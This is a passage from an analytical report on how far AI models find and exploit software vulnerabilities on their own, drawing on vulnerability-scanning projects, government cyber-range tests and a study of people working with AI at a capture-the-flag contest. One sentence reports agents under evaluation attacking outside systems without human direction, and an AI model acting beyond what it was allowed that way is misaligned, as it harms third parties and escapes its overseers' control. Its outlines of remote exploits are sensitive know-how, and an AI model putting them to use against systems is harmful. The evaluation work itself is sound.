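Improving precision saves the most reading when precision is low. Raising it from 5 to 50 percent spares a maintainer 18 reports per real flaw, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent spares less than one more. A maintainer overwhelmed by bad reports will therefore notice the arrival of a mediocre filter more than a later improvement from good to excellent.

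The answer also depends on what counts as real. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how the maintainers judged the 45 reports from the AI scan in the table. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs". Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, as following its advice would have introduced the flaw it warned about. By this count, 91 percent of the reports identified a bug or a vulnerability, but only 11 percent identified a vulnerability. Reviewers confirmed only 62.4 percent of Mythos Preview's 1,752 findings as high or critical, so they read about 1.6 reports for each serious flaw.

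The formula counts reports, but some reports take longer to check than others. A maintainer can usually settle a report quickly if it includes a proof that runs, but may have to spend a long time reading the code if it contains only an argument, even a nonsensical one.

### Where people still act

In both Anthropic's and Google's systems, people do most of their work before the agent starts and after it has a proof.

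| Step | Mythos Preview on outside projects, 2026 | Big Sleep on V8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the scaffold | People | People |
| Choose the project | People | People |
| Choose where to look | The model rates the files | New changes, once a day |
| Read, test and write the proof | The model | The model |
| Check the proof | AddressSanitizer for memory errors, then a second agent | ClusterFuzz |
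| Judge how serious it is | The model, then security contractors and maintainers | Chrome's engineers decide what needs fixing |
| Report it | People, with some reports sent unreviewed | ClusterFuzz |

By May 2026, Anthropic was offering qualifying customers a harness that helps a model map a codebase, launch agents to scan it, triage the findings and write reports. Customers still choose which code to scan, but they need less expertise to set up the search.

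Judging severity is harder to delegate to an AI system. Anthropic's contractors had mostly agreed with the model's ratings, but the maintainers of the affected software often rated the findings lower. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own public ledger. Maintainers know whether an attacker can reach a component and whether the project ever promised to protect against the attack in question, while an outside contractor may know neither.

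Reporting a flaw also takes human time. Before contacting a maintainer, Anthropic or one of its contractors reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. Some maintainers asked to receive bugs without waiting for this review, and by May 2026 Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unreviewed bugs. The wait also means that some reports arrive after the flaw has been fixed, and Garrity found 18 such cases in the ledger.

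### A short history, 2024 to 2025

In 2024, Google announced Big Sleep's first find, a flaw in SQLite. The Big Sleep team believed it was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. Google Project Zero wrote that a fuzzer designed for the particular target would probably be at least as effective. Two years later, Groß found that over six months on V8, Big Sleep had slightly outperformed such a fuzzer.

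In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. The model had no tools and could not run anything. Heelan selected about 3,300 lines of code, explained what ksmbd does, told the model to look for use-after-free flaws, and ran the same request 100 times (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*).

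The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false alarms, although the three figures add up to 102. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

A success rate of 8 percent can be useful if the search is repeated. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n runs is 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which is 57 percent for 10 runs and 90 percent for 28. But 28 runs would also produce about eight false alarms, so repeating the search is worthwhile only if checking the reports takes little effort. Heelan told a reader that with a way to verify the results, it wouldn't matter if 99 percent of them were nonsense.

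He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all of ksmbd's command handlers. It found the original flaw in only one of 100 runs. In the other reports, however, Heelan noticed a similar flaw that he had not known about. It was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. Some of o3's reports also correctly described his proposed fix for the original flaw as inadequate.

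Heelan concluded that such models would make expert researchers much more productive and were not about to replace them. His experiment supports this, since he chose the code and the type of flaw, and he recognised the new flaw among the false alarms. Later agents took over much of that work by running the code and testing suspected flaws themselves. According to Lbath and colleagues, a published harness using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro had produced reports on a production codebase by October 2026, and 94.5 percent of them were true. In Heelan's easier test, about 22 percent of o3's reports were true.

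DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The systems then ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention allowed.

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects. Together, the seven competing systems found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

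To score for finding a flaw in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave. Inaccurate submissions reduced its score, and *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that these penalties decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalties, but it lost 16.3 points and finished third, behind Trail of Bits.

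Reliability mattered even more. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored almost 80 percent more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working after close competitors' systems had stopped. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed when it ran out of resources, with nobody there to restart it.

Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with an ordinary fuzzer in laboratory conditions, so the flaws were not exceptionally hard to find. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs, where memory errors are common, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Many of the Java flaws came from unsafe use of particular functions, so some teams directed their searches at those functions and improved the automatic detectors for misuse. Tools can therefore check for some logic errors too, if someone can write down the rule in advance.

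Human preparation still shaped the final. The organisers chose the projects and supplied entry points for the systems' test inputs, and the teams had spent up to two years on their scaffolds, one of which had 53 components. Anthropic's 2026 scaffold needed little more than a general-purpose coding agent, a ranking of files and a paragraph of instructions. Lbath and colleagues treat the competition as a benchmark because most of its flaws were planted. According to them, agents were finding, proving and patching flaws in real software without human intervention by October 2025, two months after the final.

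## How much can AI do without a person?

The main evidence that AI can do this work without a person comes from tests in which someone made one request and a model did everything else. Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview are the most detailed. Since then, a British government institute, security firms and independent researchers have tested parts of this claim, and newer models have gone further than Mythos Preview.

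### What the person typed

When Carlini and colleagues had a model search FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, they added little more than one sentence to their usual request to find a vulnerability. They told the model that exploits would help them sort its findings ("please write exploits so we can submit the highest severity ones"), and nobody intervened after that.

After scanning hundreds of files over several hours, the model produced an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a FreeBSD server running NFS, a file-sharing service. Because of a 17-year-old flaw, the server copies part of an incoming login message into a buffer with 96 bytes of room, but its only length check allows 400 bytes, so an attacker can overwrite 304 bytes of neighbouring memory. The exploit uses those bytes to make the server run fragments of its own code in a new order, a standard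 technique. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes and a single message had room for only 200, so the model split it across six messages.

Shortly before, an outside company had shown that Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Although the two efforts were not a controlled comparison, the newer model exploited the flaw without the guidance the older one had needed.

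The most serious bug Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, depended on two interacting mistakes. Computers on the internet number the data they send. When some of it goes missing, the receiver reports which ranges arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The first mistake was that its code checked where a reported range ended but not where it started, which was usually harmless. The second mistake crashed the machine if a single report both closed the only gap on the list and added a new one. That looks impossible, because the range would have to start both before the gap and after everything received so far.

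But OpenBSD stores these numbers in 32 bits, so they return to zero after reaching their maximum. Because of the missing check, an attacker can report a range that begins about two billion away from the real data. The subtraction then overflows, which makes both conditions true. This lets the attacker crash the machine remotely and repeatedly, but not take control of it. The code dated from 1998.

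### From a crash to control

Carlini and colleagues ran a test that gives a better idea than those two examples of how often a model succeeds. They used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched the flaws. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the testers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In 29 further attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which is a step short of running its own code.

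The attempts drew on a common set of flaws, so the 181 exploits may not involve 181 different flaws. The testers had also given the model the flaws, so the result measures its ability to exploit them but not to find them. To attack the whole browser, an exploit for the engine would still have to get past further defences.

Anthropic tests both skills more broadly by regularly running its models on about 1,000 open-source projects, once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points (the places where outside input reaches the code). The testers grade the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to full control over what the program does next at tier 5.

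| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 150 to 175 runs | 595 runs at tiers 1 and 2 together |
| Tier 2 | About 100 runs | Included above |
| Tier 3 | 1 run | A handful at tiers 3 and 4 together |
| Tier 4 | None | Included above |
| Tier 5 | None | 10 separate targets |

Mythos Preview caused between two and four times as many low-tier crashes as its predecessor, depending on how one reads the counts. It also reached the top tier on ten fully patched programs, while its predecessor reached it on none. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a rate of one in 700. Those would be poor odds for an attacker with a single run at one particular program, but an attacker willing to break into any of the programs would have ten to choose from.

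The model succeeded much more often with known flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 memory flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025. It classed 40 as exploitable, and for more than half of those it wrote an exploit that gives an ordinary user root access. The two examples that Anthropic published need a permission that most hardened machines disable. The testers also counted nearly a dozen cases in which the model chained two, three or four new flaws into one working kernel exploit.

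The failures were mostly against targets with strong defences. Mythos Preview failed to exploit any Linux kernel flaw remotely. It found a memory flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

### What could outsiders check?

Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these (28 percent) and confirmed 90.6 percent of the ones they checked. The sample was probably not random, since Anthropic had described sending the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the share of valid findings among the rest could be lower. The firms were also working with Anthropic on its disclosures, so they were not independent of the project.

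Engineers at Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in their own systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. They considered its rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Anthropic relayed this result, but Cloudflare had little reason to overlook false alarms because it has to act on each report.

These checks didn't satisfy Schneier, who complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Outsiders did have to take most of the findings on trust, but withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal practice and doesn't show that the findings are wrong. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

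The public evidence is compatible with Schneier's view on finding vulnerabilities, but less so on exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index that allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development. In one, ExploitBench, the model receives a description of a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and earns credit for up to 16 capabilities, the last of which is running arbitrary code.

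Epoch AI then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the trend would have reached seven months later, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain. Some earlier comparisons had found the models level, partly because testers used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older benchmarks.

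The index provides much less evidence about discovery. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. The surge in reported flaws after April could also be due to companies spending much more on looking for them. Epoch AI's best guess was that Mythos Preview was better at discovery mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and rated severity more accurately.

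The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that the latest models are in line with long-term trends and that there was no sudden jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that correctly predicted scores on a programming benchmark a year later. Programming and exploit development are related skills, but exploit development could have jumped even if programming improved steadily. The autonomy account doesn't depend on whether there was a jump, because if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend in April, a model on the trend would have reached the same level by November.

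### Attacks on whole networks

An attacker who gets into one computer usually has to move through a network to reach anything valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models can do this by having them attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

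AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are puzzles that involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. But it failed at "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the equipment.

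A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. These results show that some models can complete the attack unaided, but the samples are small. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so luck could explain the difference between three and six.

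The ranges were easier to attack than most real networks because they had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and placed it inside the network, so it did not have to break in. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access.

The absence of defenders matters because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 percent. On a monitored network, the first failure may alert the defenders, who could then stop the other four.

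*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance kept rising as models used more computing during the attack, and each tenfold increase added a similar amount of progress. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and expected it to do better with more.

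AISI's tests on shorter tasks show how quickly models reached this point. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model still succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. By February 2026, AISI estimated that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview then completed every task estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so AISI could no longer estimate the length at which the model would start to fail. However, there were only six such tasks, and few experts had been timed on them.

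AISI built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, with no human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

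Zero Energy answers one of the strongest objections to the April result, that the model had only followed a path somebody had left open. The testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer could get from them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argued that these models' progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

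### Which systems worked alone, and when

Most of the evidence so far concerns a few models from two companies. Lbath and colleagues looked across the whole field, mapping the four tasks on their autonomy scale against four levels of access, from systems that only their developer can use to open-weight models that anyone can download. For each of the 16 combinations, they recorded when a system first reached each level of autonomy and how often its results were correct.

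They did much of this with AI agents, which searched more than 53,000 sources. Agents scored each combination twice, once from a prepared set of readings and once from a new search. For each task, one agent then argued for higher levels and another for lower ones. Two of the authors reviewed every entry. The final map has 128 dated steps. The main conclusions are based on the 85 steps that have direct evidence from real software. Another 35 come from benchmarks, and the authors inferred the other 8 by assuming that a result would also hold for a comparable, more widely available model.

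When the two authors first scored 16 combinations themselves, they agreed with the agents on only 10. They then wrote stricter rules, had the agents score everything again, and agreed on 15 of 16. The second figure probably overstates the method's reliability a little, because this time the authors were reviewing the agents' scores instead of producing their own. The scoring agents also ran on Claude models, which could bias the map because some of its highest scores belong to Claude. The human review is the main protection against this bias.

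The table gives the dates for finding vulnerabilities without human intervention, using direct evidence only.

| Who could use the system | Most reports correct | As precise as an expert | Expert precision on heavily audited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer or selected partners | June 2025 | August 2025 | May 2026 |
| Anyone who signed up | November 2025 | May 2026 | Not yet shown |
| Anyone who downloaded the model | April 2026 | October 2026 | Not yet shown |

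The earliest date comes from XBOW, whose agent searched for bugs on the HackerOne platform. By June 2025, the companies that received its reports had judged 72 percent of 886 closed cases to be genuine. But XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, which may account for some of that precision. Excluding XBOW, the earliest date is August 2025, when a system for Android apps reached 97 percent. The May 2026 result for the general public is better supported, because an outside security firm checked the findings of a commercial agent called Aikido Attack and confirmed 96 percent.

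By October 2026, systems at every level of access had found vulnerabilities unaided and with an expert's precision. These are the best published results, and companies rarely publish their agents' poor ones. A typical user might not get the same results from the same model. Lbath and colleagues rely on events in July 2026 for the top level of the scale, where agents choose their own targets. That month, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked outside systems without human direction.

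### How far the ability has spread

As long as only a few companies control the most capable models, they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. These controls are unreliable once a model can be downloaded, so the delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

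The best open-weight model in those tests was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got the same result when it made the same comparison. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had so few networks. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

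Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap in exploit development further. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 for it, by letting the model practise in controlled environments, and was concerned enough about the result to hold back the weights for two weeks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. That score is hard to interpret because the best models were already close to the ceiling on CyberGym, as Epoch AI had warned.

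In a comparison by Anthropic, Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for browser engine vulnerabilities in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview. If both models had a similar number of attempts, chance alone could easily produce this two-point gap. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its capabilities. About four months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did about as well on this test.

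Not every leading open-weight model had caught up. NIST, of which CAISI is a part, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the most capable models did so on about 20 tasks. The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better on networks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December 2026, AISI found that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

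### Does "no human during the run" mean "no human needed"?

These results show that the best models can carry out long technical attacks without human help during the run. But all the tests depended on work that people did before or after the run, so we can't conclude that the models don't need skilled people.

Before the model started work, Anthropic's researchers built the scaffold and chose the software. They also chose to focus on memory errors, partly because their team had long experience of exploiting them and could check the results efficiently. AISI's testers gave the model a goal and a way into the network. Most exploit benchmarks give the model more help by describing the flaw.

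This preparation is skilled work, but most of it only has to be done once, since Anthropic used the same simple scaffold on one project after another. It therefore supports the multiplier account less than it first seems to, because that account depends on expert judgement staying scarce as the number of findings grows. With the preparation already in place, for example, Anthropic engineers without security training woke up to a finished exploit. This is an anecdote, though, and doesn't show how often such requests fail.

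The work after the run, by contrast, grows with every finding. Anthropic called human triage and review the "rate limiting step" in its disclosures. VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into the project. Part of this delay was a choice, since Anthropic could have sent its reports unreviewed, and it said in April that it might eventually have to relax its rules. But without that review, the maintainers would have had to check the reports themselves.

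Attackers only need an exploit that works, so they can skip most of this and test the exploit by running it. Carlini and colleagues spent several days verifying and writing up the two Linux exploits they published, and still expected to have made some mistakes in the explanation. They didn't doubt that the exploits worked, because running them gave them root access.

Going from "no human during the run" to "no human needed" is much easier to justify for attack than for defence. Even for attack, the tests left out some of the difficulty. A real attacker usually has to get into the network first, then avoid people looking for intruders. The Zero Energy result suggests that stronger controls alone won't stop the newest models, but AISI's earlier ranges cannot show how models would cope with a security team that responds to them.

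A person can also be useful without being necessary. Mythos Preview found browser flaws and built the first working parts of its exploits by itself before Anthropic's staff helped it. In one case, together they produced a web page that could write to the core of a visitor's operating system. The tests do not show whether the model could have finished the exploits alone, or whether people with less experience could have helped it as much.

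## How much does the user's skill matter?

In a hypothetical example, an experienced researcher finds ten vulnerabilities a month without AI and 40 with it, while a beginner finds none without it. If the beginner finds one a month with AI, AI has widened the gap between them, as the multiplier account predicts. If the beginner finds 35, AI has made most of the researcher's training unnecessary, which fits the autonomy account better.

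The researcher gains the same amount in both cases, so a company's report that its experts found four times as many flaws fits either account. To tell them apart, we need results from beginners, and ideally from the model working alone. If the model finds 35 flaws by itself, the beginner contributed almost nothing.

### Four companies' experts, May 2026

In one week of May 2026, four companies described how they were using the newest models to look for vulnerabilities. All four had assigned experienced security staff to the work, so their reports contain little evidence about beginners, but they do show what the experts spent their time on.

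Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products in about a month, using Claude Mythos Preview and models from OpenAI. It found 75 vulnerabilities, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), by the company's product chief, Klarich, reports that the 75 issues made 26 CVE records, while the company usually publishes fewer than five a month. Both comparisons set a first full scan of all the company's products against ordinary months, so some of the increase comes from searching more code and finding flaws that had built up over time.

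The staff spent what Klarich called a tremendous amount of time building a harness that gave the models threat intelligence, background on the products and limits on what they could do. About 30 percent of the findings were false alarms, so at that rate the staff would have had to check about 107 findings to get 75 real ones. The false-alarm rate varied widely with the context the researchers supplied, and Axios reported that it fell as the company taught the models about the software they were searching. This suggests that the user's knowledge affects the quality of the output, although the company published no comparison of the rates with and without that knowledge.

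The models also did some things that used to require an expert. In the company's tests, they produced working exploits more than 70 percent of the time. In several cases, they combined flaws that might not have deserved disclosure on their own into a high-severity vulnerability.

Microsoft built more of its experts' knowledge into its scanning system, MDASH, which helped its researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication code, four of them critical. *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes how MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents. Some look for particular types of flaw, others generate arguments for and against each finding, and others write inputs that trigger the flaw. Several of the system's builders came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

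Windows specialists can add plugins to MDASH containing facts that a model is unlikely to know from public code, such as the kernel's rules for locking shared data. One plugin builds files that trigger suspected flaws in a Windows logging component. MDASH rediscovered 96 percent of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed in that component over five years, and Microsoft partly credited the plugin for this result.

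But MDASH also did well without special preparation. Microsoft ran it with default settings on a private test driver that the company uses to interview security researchers. MDASH found all 21 flaws Microsoft had planted and raised no false alarms. A single run on planted flaws is limited evidence, but because the driver was private, the models had probably never seen it in training.

In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, who leads the lab behind this work, gave two more reasons to doubt that each search needs an expert. Kim said that a general model without specialised instructions catches more than half of the bugs, although these tend to be shallow. Kim also said that any full-time Microsoft employee can start MDASH from a laptop, and that Windows developers found vulnerabilities much faster when they scanned their own code with it. Those developers know their code well,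 but most are presumably not vulnerability researchers.

Cisco published a free blueprint for a system of this kind. *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* lists eight core agent roles, about 130 requirements and eleven fixed principles, each drawn from a failure in Cisco's own system. Cisco warns in the specification that a leading model makes plausible but wrong claims so often that "unreviewed output" is "worthless", Axios reported. Making the models state claims in a checkable form and then check them helped more than telling them to be more careful. Cisco still wants a person to make the final decision.

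In June, Cisco reported scanning 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks, a job it estimated would have taken its research team eight years. Fewer than 3 percent of the findings were false positives, but people and AI had validated the findings together, and Cisco did not say whether it counted the false positives before or after that step. It also did not say how many vulnerabilities it found. Cisco compared an untrained user of these models to a cyclist in a Formula One car, who might get round the track but would not win the race. It did not test this by giving its system to untrained users.

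Ten experts from different parts of XBOW evaluated Mythos Preview. When it powered XBOW's own agents, it missed 42 percent fewer flaws than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a benchmark of live websites, and 55 percent fewer when both models could also read the sites' source code. Ziegler rated it less highly at validating exploits and found its judgement mixed.

In one of XBOW's tests, models judged whether a script could run without affecting the target site. Mythos Preview was right in 77.8 percent of cases and Opus 4.6 in 81.2 percent. Mythos Preview often applied rules literally and missed their purpose. Anthropic's much smaller model Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1 percent, but XBOW's staff had tuned the prompts for it. The comparison was therefore unfair to the larger models, but it suggests that careful prompting can matter more than the choice of model on a task like this.

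As at Anthropic, the experts built some things once and repeated other work for every product or finding.

| Company | Work done once | Work repeated for each product or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | The scanning harness | Supplying context, removing false alarms |
| Microsoft | Specialised agents, debate and proof stages | Plugins for unusual components, triage and repair |
| Cisco | The blueprint, test setups and rules for priorities | Helping to validate findings, making the final decision |
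| XBOW | Attack tools and validation software | Precise prompts and a description of the threats to consider |

Companies are trying to automate the repeated work too. Kim said that when researchers report a bug, developers often reply that the behaviour is intended and documented. Kim's team therefore built one agent to argue the developer's side and another to argue the attacker's. If they can't agree, the system marks the finding as doubtful and spends more effort checking it. Curl's maintainers made the same kind of judgement by hand when they reviewed Mythos Preview's findings.

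Some of the repeated work will probably stay with experts for longer. Kim said agents still struggle with side channels, where a program leaks secrets through details such as its timing, and with code that doesn't match a formal specification.

### One researcher, one model and $25

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to divide credit between a researcher and a model. Adam Kues, of the security company Searchlight Cyber, reported a remote code execution (RCE) flaw in WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaw allowed an attacker to run commands on the server from elsewhere. In *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, Kues (2026) put the cost of finding it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at $25.

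Brokers' prices are thus 20,000 times the $25 Kues spent on the model. But a broker's price reflects how rare and useful an exploit is, and the $25 does not include the researcher's time or training. The comparison shows that the computing needed to find such a flaw can be very cheap, but not that anyone with $25 could find one.

The published descriptions also differ on what the model did. Kues's headline credits it with helping to find the flaw. *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* (Poireault, 2026) describes a researcher who discovered the vulnerability and used the model to develop a chain of exploits. The model therefore contributed to discovery, the most important step under the autonomy account, in the first version, but sped up only the later work in the second. Both versions involve a professional, so the case fits the multiplier account. It would count against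 that account only if a beginner could have done the same.

### A competition between people and agents

Few studies have measured how people of different skill levels work with the same models and then tested the models alone on the same problems. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) did both at a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest on a university campus, where players score points by recovering hidden text called flags. The 17 challenges, worth 7,700 points in total, were new and unpublished, so neither the players nor the models could have seen the solutions.

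Of the 95 players, 41 took part in the study. Thirty-four were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a contest, and only three rated themselves as experts. All 41 could use a chat assistant that offered three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5. Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 messages from the chats of 38 participants.

Beforehand, 80 percent of participants said they would work with AI by trial and error, but they most often pasted in a whole challenge and added something like "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, they usually ran it straight away. The median time between the suggestion and the participant's message with the result was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1 percent of the suggested commands. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the chats and thought that participants were often just passing messages between the AI and the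 computer.

Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62 percent of their tasks, compared with 27 percent for those with less. The more experienced participants were also much more likely to use deliberate prompting techniques, such as working through a challenge in steps. The assistant made more errors for less experienced participants, who also received 91 percent of its safety refusals. One triggered a refusal by asking for a target's social security number without explaining that it was part of a puzzle.

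Experience with AI partly made up for a lack of security knowledge:

| Participants | Result |
|---|---|
| Little security knowledge, little AI experience | 85% solved one challenge or none |
| Little security knowledge, more AI experience | 91% solved several challenges |
| More security knowledge, little AI experience | Two of three solved one challenge or none |
| More of both | Generally the highest scores |

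This evidence that AI improves beginners' performance is weaker than it looks because of how Tang and colleagues measured AI experience. They asked participants how many security challenges they had already solved with AI, so people with high numbers had practised solving security challenges as well as writing prompts. The groups were also small, and the smallest had three people.

Security knowledge still helped on the harder challenges. Knowledgeable players told the assistant what they suspected and gave it relevant observations, for example that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Players without that knowledge often gave too little information at the start and then followed a wrong idea for a long time. Some of the weakest players kept submitting the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, which worked only 13 percent of the time.

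One complete beginner did much better by asking the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas and applying them to the next task. This participant finished with the second-highest score among the players with no security knowledge, and said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

Tang and colleagues also ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, each with the three models available to the participants. The best, a commercial security agent running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges and scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. That took about four hours and cost roughly $96 in model use. Claude Code, running the same model, would have come third.

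The models could solve many more of the challenges than most people solved with them. Tang and colleagues concluded that poor prompts and missing context were often the bottleneck, rather than the models' reasoning. This weakens the multiplier account, since many participants' involvement lowered the result. But prompting may not explain the whole gap, because the best agents could also install tools and run commands themselves, while participants had to copy the results back to a chat window.

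The choice of model mattered at least as much as the agent's design. The winning agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 when it used the older Haiku 3.5. An agent designed for such contests solved only 3 of the 17 challenges even with Sonnet 4.5, partly because its fixed set of tools could not handle unexpected problems.

After those runs, the developers of the best agent returned to its five failures and gave it occasional help. It solved two more and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. In one of the two, the agent had to find the password for a program that opened a window, but its environment had no display, and it used up its budget trying to make the program run. Someone with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code, but otherwise left the work to the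 agent.

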